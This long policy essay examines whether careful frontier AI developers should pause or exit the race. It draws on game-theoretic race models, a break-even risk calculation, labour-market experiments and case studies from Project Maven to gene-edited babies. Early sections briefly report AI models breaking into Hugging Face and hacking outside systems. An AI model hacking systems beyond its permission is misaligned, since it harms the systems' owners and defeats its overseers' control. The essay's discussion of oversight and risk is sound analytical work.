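In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing down, and OpenAI replied that governments should decide. Neither company committed to slowing down in this exchange. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government.

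"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July letter, was also a request to the US government, so signing it didn't oblige anyone to stop work.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

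The first of Amodei's three steps was to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic adopted this step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei's call to slow down, though their support doesn't commit their companies to anything.

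This step doesn't slow anyone down, but the others depend on it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real pause, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be spending the time on the next stage of training, as it would have anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably reveal a fake pause. An evaluator working inside the company could settle the question sooner, and could also tell one company whether another had kept to a deal.

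In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Anthropic would need its rivals to join, and antitrust law makes this hard even if they are willing. US law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. An agreement to hold back better models could look like such a restriction, and a safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe engineering. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company that paused on its own, as Irving suggests, would avoid most of this difficulty because it would have no agreement with a competitor.

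Only governments can take the third step, which is for democratic countries to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and verify what they do. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that each company is to have its work checked at four levels, partly by outside evaluators and partly by its board. The companies police themselves, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

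An agreement that is only morally binding is a written norm. This one covers how companies build frontier AI, not whether they do, so it is much less likely to drive careful developers out. Its terms are audits and oversight, which a careful company can provide without losing much of its lead. For the same reason, it does little to slow anyone. It also leaves out Moonshot and every other Chinese developer.

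The accord also gives outsiders no power over a signatory that ignores it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

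### The five principles of November

In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law. He had already taken some steps towards the essay's five principles, but a company acting alone can make only limited progress on most of them.

| Principle | What Anthropic has done alone | What it would take to cover everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports | A law |
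| Independent testing and auditing | Invited outside evaluators in | A law, with government agencies or licensed testers to carry it out |
| Embedded evaluators | Adopted the practice in September | Matching promises from rivals, or a law |
| A speed limit on AI improving AI | Will try a 14-day wait | A law setting a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A law, or an agreement among rivals that antitrust law allows |

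Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

The speed limit, the most specific attempt to slow development, would make a company wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage, because they can use their newest models for research immediately.

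A fixed delay before a developer uses a new model internally may also be easier to check than a pause. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version of a model, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It could keep training the model during that time, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Other companies would then have a date and a fingerprint as evidence, which are far less ambiguous than a rival's announcement that it has paused. The auditor would still need some way to tell whether staff were secretly using the model early.

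Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait before each new model helps with research, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a two-week wait before each new model helps with research does more than a single six-week delay in training, because it slows the research itself.

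### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for example by burdening smaller competitors. Anthropic might well benefit in this way. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company that has none. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared.

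Other parts of the plan count against the charge. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, and that is often Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to be able to exceed federal requirements in most areas, and he says that complying with federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would be more likely to ask for a single national rule and protection from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Even if the charge were true, it wouldn't show that the plan would fail, because a rule can make the world safer and also help the company that proposed it.

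### Pausing first as a country

Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it can't make the risk very small. He believes making it very small would take many years of slower progress, and America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, America would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

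This is close to Irving's design, except that a country would pause instead of a company. It avoids one problem the company would face, because a national pause would bind careful and reckless American developers alike. The government would still have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rival meant to stop, but governments have intelligence agencies and long experience of judging each other's intentions. The larger risk is probably that, once the pause had begun, politicians would disagree about whether the talks had failed.

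## When the exit of careful developers raises total risk

People who disagree about stopping alone often disagree about how likely various things are. A short calculation shows which of these likelihoods matter, and roughly how much. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose some developer will eventually build an AI capable enough to cause a disaster. Let p be the chance that a careful developer gets there first. Let c be the chance of disaster if a careful developer does, and k the chance if a reckless one does. With everyone racing, the total risk is

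pc + (1 − p)k

Now suppose the careful developers all leave. Let q be the chance that their exit brings about a binding halt, which prevents the disaster. If there is no halt, a reckless developer gets there first, but later than a careful one might have. Let s be the share of the risk that the extra time removes, for instance because researchers use it to work on safety. The total risk is then

(1 − q)(1 − s)k

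Take p = 0.6, c = 0.10 and k = 0.30. If everyone races, the risk is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. If the careful developers leave and nothing else changes, it rises to 0.30. If their exit has a 40% chance of causing a halt, the risk stays at 0.18, because there is a 60% chance of no halt and 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful stay | Risk if they leave and no halt follows | Break-even chance of a halt (q) |
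| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The extra time removes a fifth of the risk (s = 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Careful developers are only slightly safer (c = 0.25) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The others become safer after the exit (k falls to 0.25) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| The others become more dangerous (k rises to 0.35) | 0.18 | 0.35 | About 0.49 |

In the last two rows, the exit changes how the remaining developers behave. They might race less because they have fewer rivals, or take fewer precautions because nobody is setting a good example.

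If the exit doesn't change k and the extra time doesn't help, the break-even value of q is p(1 − c/k). This is the chance that a careful developer would have won, multiplied by the proportion of the risk that its care would have removed. Only the ratio of c to k matters, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the break-even value. Someone who thinks AI is ten times less dangerous than in the example, whoever builds it, should still want a 40% chance of a halt before telling careful developers to leave.

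Yudkowsky and Soares put both c and k close to 1, so on their estimates almost any chance of a halt justifies leaving. Dearnaley's hypothetical company has c = 0.20 and k = 0.40. If it had an even chance of finishing first, leaving would be justified only if the chance of a halt, q, were at least 0.25.

The effects are smaller if only some careful developers leave. If one company's exit cuts p from 0.6 to 0.4, the risk rises to 0.22, and an 18% chance that the exit causes a halt would offset the increase. If the companies stay but lose some of their most careful staff, p stays the same and c rises. Doubling c to 0.20 raises the risk to 0.24, and a 25% chance that the resignations cause a halt would offset that increase.

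Two of the simplifications make leaving look better than it may be. The calculation assumes that a halt would remove all the risk, but a halt might break down, or governments might lift it too early. If it removed only half the risk, the break-even chance in the original example would double to 80%. The calculation also assumes that there will be no halt if the careful developers stay. If there were a 20% chance of one anyway, their exit would have to raise that chance to 52% to break even. The exit would do harm if governments listened less to companies that had left the field.

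### Why somebody usually goes ahead

The calculation assumes that someone reckless will carry on. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this is likely even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can go ahead with something that affects everybody, the member most optimistic about it decides for the whole group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

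Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

A norm changes these figures less than the number of developers who obey it would suggest, because it mostly removes those who would have held back anyway. Suppose five of the ten developers are careful, with a 2% chance each of going ahead wrongly, and the other five have an 18% chance each. The chance that at least one goes ahead wrongly is 66%. If all five careful developers leave, that chance falls only to 63%.

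The curse therefore supports the worry's premise that somebody won't comply, but it doesn't show that careful developers make things worse by leaving. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, which amounts to setting c equal to k. On that assumption, leaving does little good but no harm.

The model doesn't fit AI companies exactly. The five developers in the example make their mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. That would make the 41% too high. On the other hand, everyone in the model wants only what is good for the world, while AI companies also want to make money.

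The curse also gives careful companies a reason to doubt their own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone about to go ahead should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that rational agents can allow for the curse, so it doesn't afflict everyone. A company that thinks its own superintelligence would be safe enough should consider whether it is just the most optimistic of several companies and has put its own c too low.

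Other remedies in the paper include deferring to existing laws and customs, or holding a majority vote among everyone able to go ahead. These lift the curse only if everyone complies, including reckless developers.

A similar problem affects a pause that needs every developer to join, because the developer most pessimistic about it decides for everyone. If the pause would be good for the world and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that it fails.

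### What happens in a race when a team drops out

Economists and AI researchers have built several models of races to develop AI. In most of them, the race becomes safer when a developer leaves, which counts against the worry that the exit of careful developers would raise total risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team picks the level of precautions that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

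When no team knows how skilled anyone is, even itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

Here n is the number of teams. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds another team succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The range of skill, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The formula applies when μ is less than e × n. Otherwise, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 80% with five teams, 75% with four, 67% with three and 50% with two.

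When a team leaves, the race gets safer because each remaining team is more likely to win. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so a better chance of winning gives it more reason to be careful.

Departures also reduce the risk when every team knows how skilled all the others are, but they can increase it when each team knows only its own skill. The risk rises when only the less skilled teams take risks, because a less skilled team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, for example, the risk rises from 1.6% to 3% when three teams become two. Departures increase the risk only where skill matters a great deal, and there the risk is low to begin with.

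But no team in the model is more careful by nature than the others. They cut corners only because they are competing, and a team with no rivals would take every precaution. The model can therefore show how an exit might lower k, but not what the world loses when an unusually careful team leaves.

Applying the model's proportions to the break-even calculation gives a rough comparison of the two effects. Going from three teams to two cuts the risk by a quarter. If k fell by the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.225, the break-even q would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. Going from five teams to four cuts the risk by only a sixteenth, which would lower the break-even q to 0.36. The frontier has four top companies and several developers close behind, so a single exit would probably have an effect closer to the smaller one. For the exit to break even without a halt or any useful extra time, k would have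 to fall to 0.18.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, found a similar pattern in a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety, and research that makes its models more capable. The labs compete for a commercial prize, but an accident at any of them ruins them all. The chance of catastrophe is 81% with four labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. Gan set the three-lab figure to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of these numbers isn't evidence about the real risk. The labs are also equally careful, each spending 5% of its computing power on safety.

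Gan also modelled one of the three labs almost stopping its capability research. The other two respond by cutting the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule made all three slow down as much as the first, the risk would fall to 6%, so in this model one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would. But if the prize is small enough compared with what a lab would be worth without it, the other labs speed up when one lab slows down a little.

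### Staying and slowing down

These results compare races with and without a given company, but the company could also stay and go more slowly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between speed and safety. In this model too, more firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A cautious government project could have the same effect.

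That would favour a careful company staying, as long as its rivals believed it would go slowly. Anthropic has made such a commitment harder to believe by dropping its promise to pause. In these models, a company that stays at the frontier by matching its rivals' speed is another competitor, however good its intentions.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If it is high enough, they don't race forever, and they can settle into a pattern in which the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models from each other.

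This suggests that k might not be very high even among developers who don't care about the public, as long as they understand the danger to themselves. The most reckless developers may not understand it. In some versions of the model, firms also hold back now because they expect that if either stops holding back, both will race later. A company that has left for good can't race later, so its exit would remove that reason to hold back.

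In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of competing firms, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop, as long as the danger is large compared with the profits. When the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will quit first. If real companies behaved this way, one company's exit could lead others to follow, though Karnofsky doubts that all real companies are like this.

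### When the developer left behind is more dangerous

These models come closest to the worry in a race where the developer that carries on is also less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a version of the same model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months.

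Gan then tested two rules that slow the leader without stopping it. One limits its monthly risk, and the other delays its use of new models for research. Both make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total chance of one. They slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its AI is already very capable, which lets the less safe follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. The example shows that restraining a careful developer can raise total risk, but Gan assumed that the follower was less safe rather than measuring its safety.

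A follower might also become less reckless once it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. If they are bitter enemies and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version to avoid losing, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the enmity is only moderate, or the trailing state is much weaker, it waits and becomes dangerous only once it has caught up. So when a careful leader pauses and lets a rival catch up, the effect on k depends partly on how desperate the rival was.

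*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave like this. Participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when it would end. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after a rival had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but the result fits Decker's view that recklessness comes largely from a developer's position in the race.

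### What the calculation can't settle

None of these models supplies real values for p, c, k, q or s. Five questions of fact remain:

- **Who would leave?** The calculation assumes that a norm removes the careful developers and only them. If it also removed many reckless ones, p would fall less and the field might slow down more.
- **How long would the others take to reach the same capability?** A few months would probably leave s close to zero. Several years could make it large, if people used the time well.
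- **How much safer is AI built by a careful developer?** In the example, raising c from 0.10 to 0.25 cuts the break-even q from 0.40 to 0.10, a bigger change than any other in the table.
- **Would the remaining developers become more careful or less?** Most of the race models point to more, but they leave out safety methods and standards that one company copies from another.
- **Would the exit make a binding halt more likely?** The necessary increase ranges from about 10 to 49 percentage points in the table, and no leading developer has ever left the frontier in protest, so there is no direct evidence of how governments would respond.

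## Who left and who stayed when other work was stigmatized

The break-even calculation was based on the assumption that a norm would remove careful developers and leave reckless ones. Economists have used laboratory markets and company records to test whether disapproval sorts people and firms this way. Several other technologies have lost their most respectable developers since 2018, and what happened next is fairly well known.

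### Who takes a disreputable job

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) set up small labour markets and watched who applied for dishonest jobs. Participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll at someone else's expense. The economists classed people who lied for gain as having low moral concern, and the rest as having high moral concern.

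In the first experiment, 240 people competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. Some groups had a harmless job. In the others, the worker had to send a client a false recommendation to choose the only option out of ten that would earn the client nothing and take one child's malaria treatment away from a UNICEF fund.

Almost everyone applied for the harmless job. People with low moral concern applied for the dishonest job 91% of the time, and people with high concern did so 62% of the time. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more per round, roughly the same in dollars. Firms filled fewer than four dishonest jobs a round on average, while the harmless market settled at six.

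People with high moral concern might have stayed away because each unfilled job meant one fewer client misled. The second experiment, with 354 people, removed that reason by always having four jobs and using a computer to do any that people refused. In the immoral version, workers passed on a false statement about gun deaths and moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which was very unpopular with participants. Workers could give up 0.20 francs of their pay to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60, but the computer never did this. Anyone who wanted to limit the harm therefore had a reason to take the job.

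People with high moral concern still applied less often than the others (79% against 97%), and people with low concern were 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up in the job. This is good evidence that disapproval can drive scrupulous people out of stigmatized work even when they could do some good by staying.

The experiment also measured how workers behaved in the jobs. Some groups had the reverse job, moving money from the National Rifle Association to the gun-safety charity, and workers in it could pay the same amount to do more good. Across both jobs, people with high moral concern paid 40% of the time and people with low concern 16% of the time, so replacing high-concern workers with low-concern ones does change how the work is done.

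But workers in the immoral job paid about 34% of the time, twice as often as workers in the good one. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Better pay may explain part of the gap. After adjusting for wages, it falls from 17 percentage points to about 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Some workers may also have wanted to make up for taking the immoral job. Whatever the reason, people who stay in disreputable work don't necessarily stop caring about the harm it does.

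The pay difference seems to exist outside the laboratory too. In Swiss wage data from 2010 to 2016, the economists found that pay was 7% to 15% higher in industries that people rated one standard deviation more immoral, after adjusting for differences between workers and industries. Other features of those industries could explain some of this gap.

Disapproval therefore works partly like a tax on employers. Whether it shrinks an activity depends on how much employers will pay to continue. In the first experiment, they hired fewer people as wages rose, but in the second they hired four people whatever the wage. Frontier AI companies are probably closer to the second case, since they already pay researchers very large amounts. Even so, they can't quickly replace someone with a very rare skill, however much they pay.

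These results suggest that a norm would drive out people with scruples. But a game about lying for a few francs doesn't measure caution about catastrophic risk, so those people may or may not be the cautious ones.

### Whether a norm can defeat the replacement excuse

Schneider and colleagues found that participants avoided an immoral job even though someone or something else would do it if they refused. In other experiments, people have used the same fact as a reason to go ahead.

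In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people €10 to have a mouse killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 252 participants described in an earlier version (Falk and Szech 2017), 124 each decided the fate of one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

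A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, even though a decisive choice there would kill eight mice instead of one. People who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. In every group, all the mice were killed.

Falk and Szech found the same pattern when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In one version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier members' choices. The first person was about as generous as someone deciding alone. Once one member had taken the money, which cancelled the whole group's donation, hardly any later members turned it down. When the groups played a second time, people chose more selfishly, presumably because they had seen what others did.

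Developers who believe a rival has already broken a norm might react in the same way. But the excuse is unusually strong in these games, because once one person defects, further defections do no extra harm. An extra developer at the frontier probably does add to the danger, as most of the race models suggest.

Researchers disagree about whether a norm can stop people from excusing a selfish act by saying that someone else would do it. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people in their experiments didn't use this excuse if a social norm classed the act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when another person could take the same opportunity. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) was more cautious, stating only that their data fit the possibility that a clear norm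 "can limit" the excuse's effect.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports a case in which a norm failed completely. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In two versions of the market, each person could make only a few trades, so anyone who refused to trade reduced the total number of trades. In the third, any trader could supply or buy everything, so one person's refusal had no effect on the total.

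| How much each person could trade | Share who tried to trade for tiny gains |
| --- | --- |
| One unit | 16% |
| Three units | 32% |
| The whole market | 83% |

People judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but in the third they stopped following that norm. Ziegler and colleagues also ran the third market with only people whose moral concern was close to average, and the norm collapsed just as badly. Ordinary people gave up on the norm because they expected others to trade anyway, so its collapse can't be explained simply by the least scrupulous traders taking over.

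Just hearing the excuse may encourage people to use it. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 2,414 Germans chose between cheaper products and ones that caused lower carbon emissions, such as an €85 flight and a €110 train journey. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, people who had read statements like this made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also thought selfish choices were more common and felt less bad about them. If AI researchers respond in the same way, executives weaken the norm a little each time they say that a rival would carry on regardless.

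The two sets of market results may be compatible, because a norm seems to hold better when a refusal visibly reduces the harm than when competitors can cause all of the same harm instead. Frontier AI falls somewhere between Ziegler and colleagues' second and third markets. There are few leading developers, so losing one matters, but the others could serve its customers.

### When firms sell what they are ashamed of

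Firms can respond to disapproval by selling the part of the business that attracts it. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They compared the change in each plant's toxic chemical releases after its sale with the change at plants that weren't sold.

Public pressure led firms to sell polluting plants. After a damaging environmental incident, a firm's chance of selling one rose by 1.3 percentage points, which nearly doubled the average rate. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be sold. The buyers were under less pressure than the sellers, being 7.9 percentage points more likely to be privately owned and 5.1 points less likely to have a rating for environmental and social conduct. So the firms sold to owners who had less reason to care about public disapproval, as people who worry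 about reckless developers would expect.

Duchin and colleagues found no rise or fall in pollution at sold plants compared with unsold ones, even though the new owners faced less scrutiny. They also found no fall at the buyers' or sellers' other plants. One possible reason sold plants didn't pollute more is that a plant usually keeps its equipment when it changes hands, and environmental law still applies to it.

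The sellers benefited from this. Their environmental ratings improved, they faced fewer enforcement actions, and they told investors more about their green policies. Many had already done business with the buyers, so they could keep using what the plants produced. The pressure would have seemed to be working if judged by how many respectable firms had left polluting industries.

An AI company could similarly sell its models, computers and research team to a less prominent owner. The work would continue, though it might not become much more reckless, at least at first. If the company closed its frontier research instead, its rivals would have to replace that work themselves, unlike the buyer of a working plant.

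### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. The following April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

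Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long sought military work, became the main contractor. Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft also worked on the programme. It grew from a tool for examining video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. The US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. NATO bought a version in 2025.

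Google's withdrawal may have delayed parts of Maven, but it didn't shrink the programme. Google had followed its employees' norm for less than seven years when, in February 2025, it removed from its principles the promise not to build weapons, citing global competition over AI.

Palantir had fewer objections to the purpose of the work, but we can't infer from this that it built the system less carefully. A company can be enthusiastic about military AI and still care a lot about making it work properly. There is no public comparison between Palantir's software and what Google would have built, so although Maven is clear evidence that somebody will step in, it is only weak evidence that they will be reckless.

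### Police facial recognition

During the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies withdrew from police facial recognition within a week. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon banned police from using its product for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

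Clearview AI, a start-up, carried on. It had already copied more than three billion photographs from websites without the consent of the people in them, and police could search the collection for a match to a suspect's face. By 2023 the collection had passed 30 billion photographs. That year the company's chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches.

Clearview was less careful about privacy than the companies that left. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it. In 2022 it settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit by agreeing not to sell access to its collection to most private businesses in the United States. But its facial recognition software was among the most accurate that the US government's standards agency tested in 2021, so it was not technically careless.

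Clearview was selling to hundreds of police departments before June 2020, and specialist firms such as NEC and Idemia already supplied many more, so Clearview did not fill a gap left by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. Those three had only a small part of the police market, so they gave up little business by leaving, and their exit changed the technology's reputation more than its supply.

Laws did somewhat more. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did so in 2020. But the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got round local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches. New Orleans and the state of Virginia adopted strict limits, then loosened them in 2022.

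### Solar geoengineering

Harvard researchers wanted to study how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere, because such particles might cool the planet by blocking a little sunlight. Their experiment would have released at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon. In 2021 they planned to test the balloon's equipment in Sweden without releasing any dust. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay. The university ended the project in March 2024, before the balloon had flown.

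By then Luke Iseman had already tried something cruder, launching balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government or measuring the effects. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would ban such experiments, and in 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of the company's activities.

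Make Sunsets is a good example of a less careful actor going ahead after a careful one had stopped, but it didn't really replace the Harvard project. The Harvard scientists wanted measurements, which Make Sunsets' balloons didn't provide, and the balloons released far too little to affect the climate. Disapproval had stopped the useful research but not the launches, which needed little more than a weather balloon.

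Stardust, a start-up founded in 2023 by former Israeli government scientists, is a more serious successor. In October 2025 it announced $60 million of new investment to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. The company says it would deploy the technology only if governments asked it to, but unlike Harvard, it has a financial reason to want them to ask. Its critics object mostly to its secrecy and to the idea of private investors profiting from control of the climate.

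After Harvard stopped, both private companies and a government agency took up the work. In 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments with public consultation. A careful researcher's exit left room for both reckless and careful developers, and far more money has gone into the field since then than Harvard's experiment would have cost.

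### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Most scientists in the field had agreed that nobody should try this yet, because edits could go wrong and a child's descendants would inherit them.

The norm had failed in one respect, as its critics would predict. Careful researchers had held back, so the first attempt was made by someone who did not hold back. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethical approval, and his own data suggested that the editing had not worked as he intended.

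The response to He's experiment was very different from the response to Maven. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but he did not go ahead after the Russian health ministry called it premature. In the United States, Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of this kind. Nobody publicly confirmed another birth in the seven years after He's announcement, although the basic tools are cheap and people in thousands of laboratories know how to use them.

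Companies returned to embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether it could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. That year, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technique to create babies.

The newcomers have so far presented themselves as more careful than He Jiankui. Preventive said it would do the safety research first and promised not to rush. Its investors still expect the work to produce results, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had looked at countries where embryo editing might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. The norm held this work back for several years, then began to weaken when wealthy people decided the technology was worth funding.

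### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its military business in 2026 without trying to give it up. Its Claude models were the first frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. By September relations had improved enough for Anthropic to sign the White House accord alongside its rivals.

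The Pentagon had replacements almost immediately. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted, but OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" wording and relied more on existing law to enforce those limits. After heavy criticism, he admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance.

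The successors were less strict about how the military could use their models, which is a separate issue from how carefully they train them. Still, this is the closest of the five cases to the worry about frontier AI, because it involves the same companies and one of them lost a major customer over a restriction. The customer lost very little by switching, since several companies had models of similar quality.

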